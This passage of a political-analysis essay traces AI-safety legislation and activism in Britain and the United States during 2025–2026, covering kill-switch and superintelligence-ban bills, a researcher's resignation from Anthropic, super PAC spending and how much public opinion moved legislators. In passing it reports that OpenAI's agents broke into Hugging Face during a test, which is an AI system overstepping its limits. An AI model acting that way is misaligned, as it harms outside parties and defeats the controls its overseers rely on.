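It did help turn an idea that had sounded eccentric into one that a legislator could repeat. Kingdon calls this softening up. ControlAI, a British campaign group founded by Andrea Miotti, was already doing this in private meetings with politicians. In December 2025, the Labour MP Alex Sobel reminded his party in a LabourList article, *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), that its manifesto had promised binding rules for the most powerful models and that the government had yet to introduce a bill. On 29 January 2026, the House of Lords debated an international moratorium on superintelligence. Lord Hunt, who opened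 the debate, thanked ControlAI for its support, according to the transcript published by Parallel Parliament (2026).

Sobel also proposed amending a cybersecurity bill to let ministers order British data centers to shut down in an AI emergency. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* reports that more than ten MPs from several parties supported the amendment, a respectable number for a specialist cause but far too few to change the law.

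### Autumn 2026

The politics of frontier AI changed when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July. Two days later, Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require large AI companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to slow down or stop.

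Two days is very little time to write a bill, so this one was probably drafted before the Hugging Face attack made it timely. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill fits the attack poorly. The bill covers systems that a company offers to outside customers and incidents that happen outside structured testing, whereas the attack began inside a test and involved a model OpenAI had not released. As written, the bill might not have applied to the attack.

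The plans for a ban also came before the public outcry. The British bill's sponsor said in a PoliticsHome article, online by late July, that he would introduce it in September. Sanders announced his proposal on 3 September, and MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) reported on 7 September that ControlAI had drafted Sobel's bill, due the next day.

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic the next day, 8 September. International Business Times' *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction* reports that his posts drew nearly 76 million views within hours. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI do what people intend), publicly backed him and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*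 (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that Hubinger conceded the company had no plan yet.

Researchers had quit AI companies over safety before, but Coxon was more persuasive, partly because he had so little to gain. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* reports that he left after four months, two months before he would have received any Anthropic shares. Another reason was that he spoke seven weeks after the public learned what OpenAI's agents could do.

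Politicians responded within a day. Cruz called AI a catastrophic risk on a daytime television show, and Sanders cited a poll in favor of a ban. Lieu said the resignation was "exhibit number 739" for passing his bill, which illustrates Kingdon's theory well. Some House Democrats wanted the speaker, Mike Johnson, to delay a recess until Congress had passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*. Johnson didn't want Congress to take up the subject at all, the Los Angeles Times reports. In mid-September, McDaniel (2026) found in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* that lawmakers were more willing to regulate but had no quick way to do it.

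On 23 September, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar set out their plan in more detail. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes their proposals to ban superintelligence and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Their bill would also pause other advanced AI work until a federal regulator had written safety rules, which makes it the most direct attempt in Congress to control the pace of AI development.

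In Britain, more than 70 MPs and peers, about one in twenty members of the two houses, asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back Sobel's bill. The government replied that a ban was not the right approach, as Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* notes that ministers had also rejected a kill switch, and that Sobel's bill was expected to go little further than its second reading, scheduled for 13 November. Bills that individual British MPs bring without government backing rarely become law, and MPs often use them for publicity. In October, the government was still struggling to agree on how far its own rules should go, according to Breese (2026) in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*.

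The New York City Council also held a hearing on AI risk on 5 October, where AI companies and people who had recently left them testified. The council can publicize warnings, but it has no authority over training runs in San Francisco.

### From signatures to streets

Street protest grew much less than online support did. Pause AI UK's first demonstration, in 2023, consisted of two people outside Google DeepMind's office. *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026) reports that tens of thousands signed up to the campaign in the fortnight around Coxon's resignation. But when the group marched to Downing Street on 21 November, hundreds turned out, according to *London protest calls for stricter AI regulation amid growing safety concerns* (Anews, 2026). More than 300 had already marched in February.

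In a petition experiment, Battiston and colleagues found a similar gap between what people say they will do and what they do. Ministers would have had no reason in November to think there was a mass public movement. Another group, Pull The Plug, is trying a broader appeal. Its *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* advertises a London march on 5 December for democratic oversight of AI and lists misinformation, surveillance and data centers among its complaints.

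The day after the November march, an industry insider again drew more attention than the marchers when Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that superintelligence was arriving and that humanity's choices over the next year would have great consequences. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, collected the reactions. Representative Yassamin Ansari called for an urgent pause and a ban on superintelligence, and said action couldn't wait until 2027. Sanders asked the new Democratic majority for the same measures and a national moratorium on data centers. Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, pointed out that Wang had neither offered to slow Meta down nor asked the government to require it, and said he wanted democratic government, not the industry, to set the agenda for public debate.

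### Political money

Much of the organized resistance to regulation came through super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, backed by the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wanted light federal rules, while Public First, backed partly by Anthropic, wanted strict ones. The figures in the table come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, published when two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided.

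| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates for Congress backed | 48 | 17 |
| Elected | 41 (85%) | 10 (59%) |
| Race of Alex Bores, New York | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

The win rates are a poor measure of influence because Leading the Future gave to many candidates in safe seats, who would have won anyway. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that both groups also stayed out of most general elections. They fought mainly in party primaries, before most voters were paying attention.

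White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, counted 12 competitive races with a result the morning after the election, and the side backed by crypto and AI committees had lost nine. Of the $103 million those committees spent on the 12 races, 73% went to the losing side. These results are stronger evidence about crypto than about AI, since one crypto committee alone spent $166 million in total. Democrats also won nearly everywhere that year, so anyone who spent money backing Republicans in close races would have lost most of them.

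Money alone can't explain why Bores, who wrote New York's frontier AI law, lost the June primary, because his supporters at Public First outspent the industry-funded committee Leading the Future by almost two to one. His defeat is still the usual example of what the industry's money can do. Winning may even have hurt Leading the Future. OpenAI employees protested so strongly afterwards that Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million, and the investor Ron Conway, the committee's only named Democratic donor, later distanced himself from it.

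Political spending may matter more to politicians who are never its target. The Los Angeles Times cites a Politico report that some Democratic strategists were advising candidates to go easy on AI to avoid provoking big donors. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, thinks members of Congress now fear voters more than donors. In Florida, Leading the Future spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor, and he then backed state AI rules that its funders opposed.

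However, Jesse Hunt, the committee's spokesman, observed that AI regulation can't pass without 60 votes in the Senate. A group that wants no new law therefore needs only a few dozen senators who are reluctant to regulate AI, whatever happens in the close races.

### The charge that alarm is manufactured

Trump blamed the alarm on his opponents, posting in September that Democrats were perpetrating an "AI Hoax", which he compared to global warming. David Sacks spoke of an "orchestrated media campaign" to frighten the public. Vance aimed his "Trojan horse" remark at the companies, which he suspected of asking for regulation for their own benefit.

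RedState's *Dirty Little Secret Comes Out About Bernie Sander's 'Doomer' Push* (2026), a partisan article, gives the most specific version of the charge. It draws on Time and Wired for the facts that ControlAI wrote the British bill, advised on the American one, and has the support of Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic. It infers from these facts that the same hidden interest is behind both bills.

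Campaigners coordinated openly. Miotti himself writes that ControlAI gave a draft bill to congressional offices of both parties. Business lobbies and charities routinely draft laws too, and the practice is a good reason to ask who chose a bill's wording and who paid them.

They didn't necessarily create the public's concern, since pollsters who don't campaign on AI have found it too. Trump's version also has to explain why Bannon and Cruz shared the worry. And it would be odd for an investor in Anthropic to sponsor a permanent ban on what the company is trying to build.

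Vance's suspicion is easier to defend when the proposal is mild. Large developers can afford audits and reports that would strain a small rival, and a single federal standard would free them from 50 different state laws. Anthropic supported SB 53, its money went to candidates who favor regulation, and Amodei has proposed a federal law. Such support helps a bill pass, but the resulting law may require little that the company wasn't already doing. SB 1047 would have required more, and it met much stronger resistance from the industry.

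Trump's conduct suggests that he saw a political problem, whatever he thought of the danger. He signed the White House Accord with the AI companies and later announced a "Super Intelligence Force" after meeting their leaders, CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reports. On the day of the accord he also signed an order to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Hindustan Times' *‘Accuracy in language’* attributes the new name to his wish to calm fears raised by industry leaders. So the public, or the insiders it was listening to, did get the president's attention, but he responded more by managing the fear than by restraining the companies.

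### Washington since the election

Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate, and many of them took the result as a mandate to act. Casar called the result an early tremor of a much bigger "AI earthquake". Democrats will need four Republican senators to reach 60 votes. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so they would need at least 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican House members.

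More officials are now working on AI. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus with over two dozen House members from both parties. Lieu won the fourth-ranking post in the House Democratic leadership and wants his kill switch bill passed before the outgoing Congress ends, though it was still in committee in late November. Some incoming committee chairs were lobbying against a special panel on AI because it would take work away from their committees. This competition shows that AI has the committees' attention, but they can also delay each other for months.

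The main dispute over substance is about the FRONTIER Act, a bill on federal oversight of frontier AI from Democrat Lori Trahan and Republican Jay Obernolte. The original bill would have stopped states from adding their own requirements on risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reports. Trahan has been rewriting it since the election so that stricter state laws survive. Her version would also require companies to disclose recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors, and to submit to audits of it. METR attributed most of Anthropic's recent speed-up to this process, so the clause would let officials see the pace of progress but not control it. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes when Lau and colleagues wrote. House Republicans hoped to pass his legislation before the new Congress sits on 3 January, according to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США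 пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026), a Russian newspaper report.

Congress moved faster on other subjects. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that on 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on federal permits that would also protect electricity customers from the cost of data centers. Senators had introduced the bill in September, so the election didn't prompt it, but it addresses a complaint that voters had just expressed at the polls. House leaders of both parties also wanted the year-end defense bill to limit chip exports. A scandal over Nvidia's links with China strengthened that push, which owed little to public worry about the speed of AI.

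On 28 November, Trump wrote that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, would soon make the term "Super Intelligence" mandatory. He had not proposed any new duty for the companies that train AI models.

### How much was the public's doing

Incidents, insiders, companies, campaigners and voters all put pressure on governments in the same few months, so the order of events is the best available evidence of what influenced them. The kill switch bill, Sanders's announcement and Sobel's plan all came before Coxon's posts, and British peers had debated a moratorium in January. This order doesn't favor a simple account in which the public became alarmed and politicians followed. Mynet's *Yapay zekâda işler ciddileşti! “Çernobil boyutunda felaket” uyarısı geldi*, a Turkish report on the two bans, attributes much of legislators' new interest to the Hugging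 Face attack.

Opinion about the pace of AI also changed too little to explain the timing by itself. Most voters already wanted AI slowed in 2023, when Congress did almost nothing, and polls since then suggest only a modest rise in unease. Voters' existing support for slowing AI can explain why politicians of both parties thought it safe to respond to the attack by demanding controls rather than defending a successful American industry. The importance people gave the issue may have changed more than their opinions did, but no published poll reliably measured this both before and after July.

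One way to isolate the public's part would be to compare legislators who heard from many constituents with similar ones who heard from few. Suppose 10% of each group supported a pause before Coxon's posts, and that afterwards the figures were 30% among those with full inboxes and 22% among the rest. The news reached everyone, so it would account for the 12-point rise in the quieter group. The constituents' messages would account for the other 8 points, provided the groups would otherwise have moved together:

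(30 − 10) − (22 − 10) = 8

That condition is hard to meet, because people tend to write to a politician who seems likely to listen. Comparing states by public opinion wouldn't help much either, since opinion hardly differs between them. In exit polls quoted by the Cato Institute, 58% of voters in Ohio, 56% in Texas and 55% in Mississippi thought AI would hurt society.

An experiment avoids both difficulties. In 2008, the political scientists Daniel Butler and David Nickerson surveyed people in New Mexico about a spending proposal and sent a randomly chosen half of the state's legislators the results for their own districts. These legislators were more likely than the others to vote as their constituents wished. A campaign group could do the same with a bill on frontier AI. Legislators' phone logs and staff memos would also help, if they ever become public.

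Public pressure has also failed. Majorities have wanted stronger federal regulation for years and have not got it. Britain's government won an election on a promise of binding rules and still had no bill more than two years later. Public opinion has had the most effect when it helped to block something, such as the moratorium on state laws or a data center, and when governors, mayors or state legislators wanted the same result. It has so far given politicians a reason to impose new duties on frontier developers, but insiders and accidents have determined when they acted, and campaigners or companies have usually written the text.

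If the new Congress takes up a bill to control AI training in a month with no new break-in or resignation in the news, pressure from voters will be a more likely cause than it was in September.
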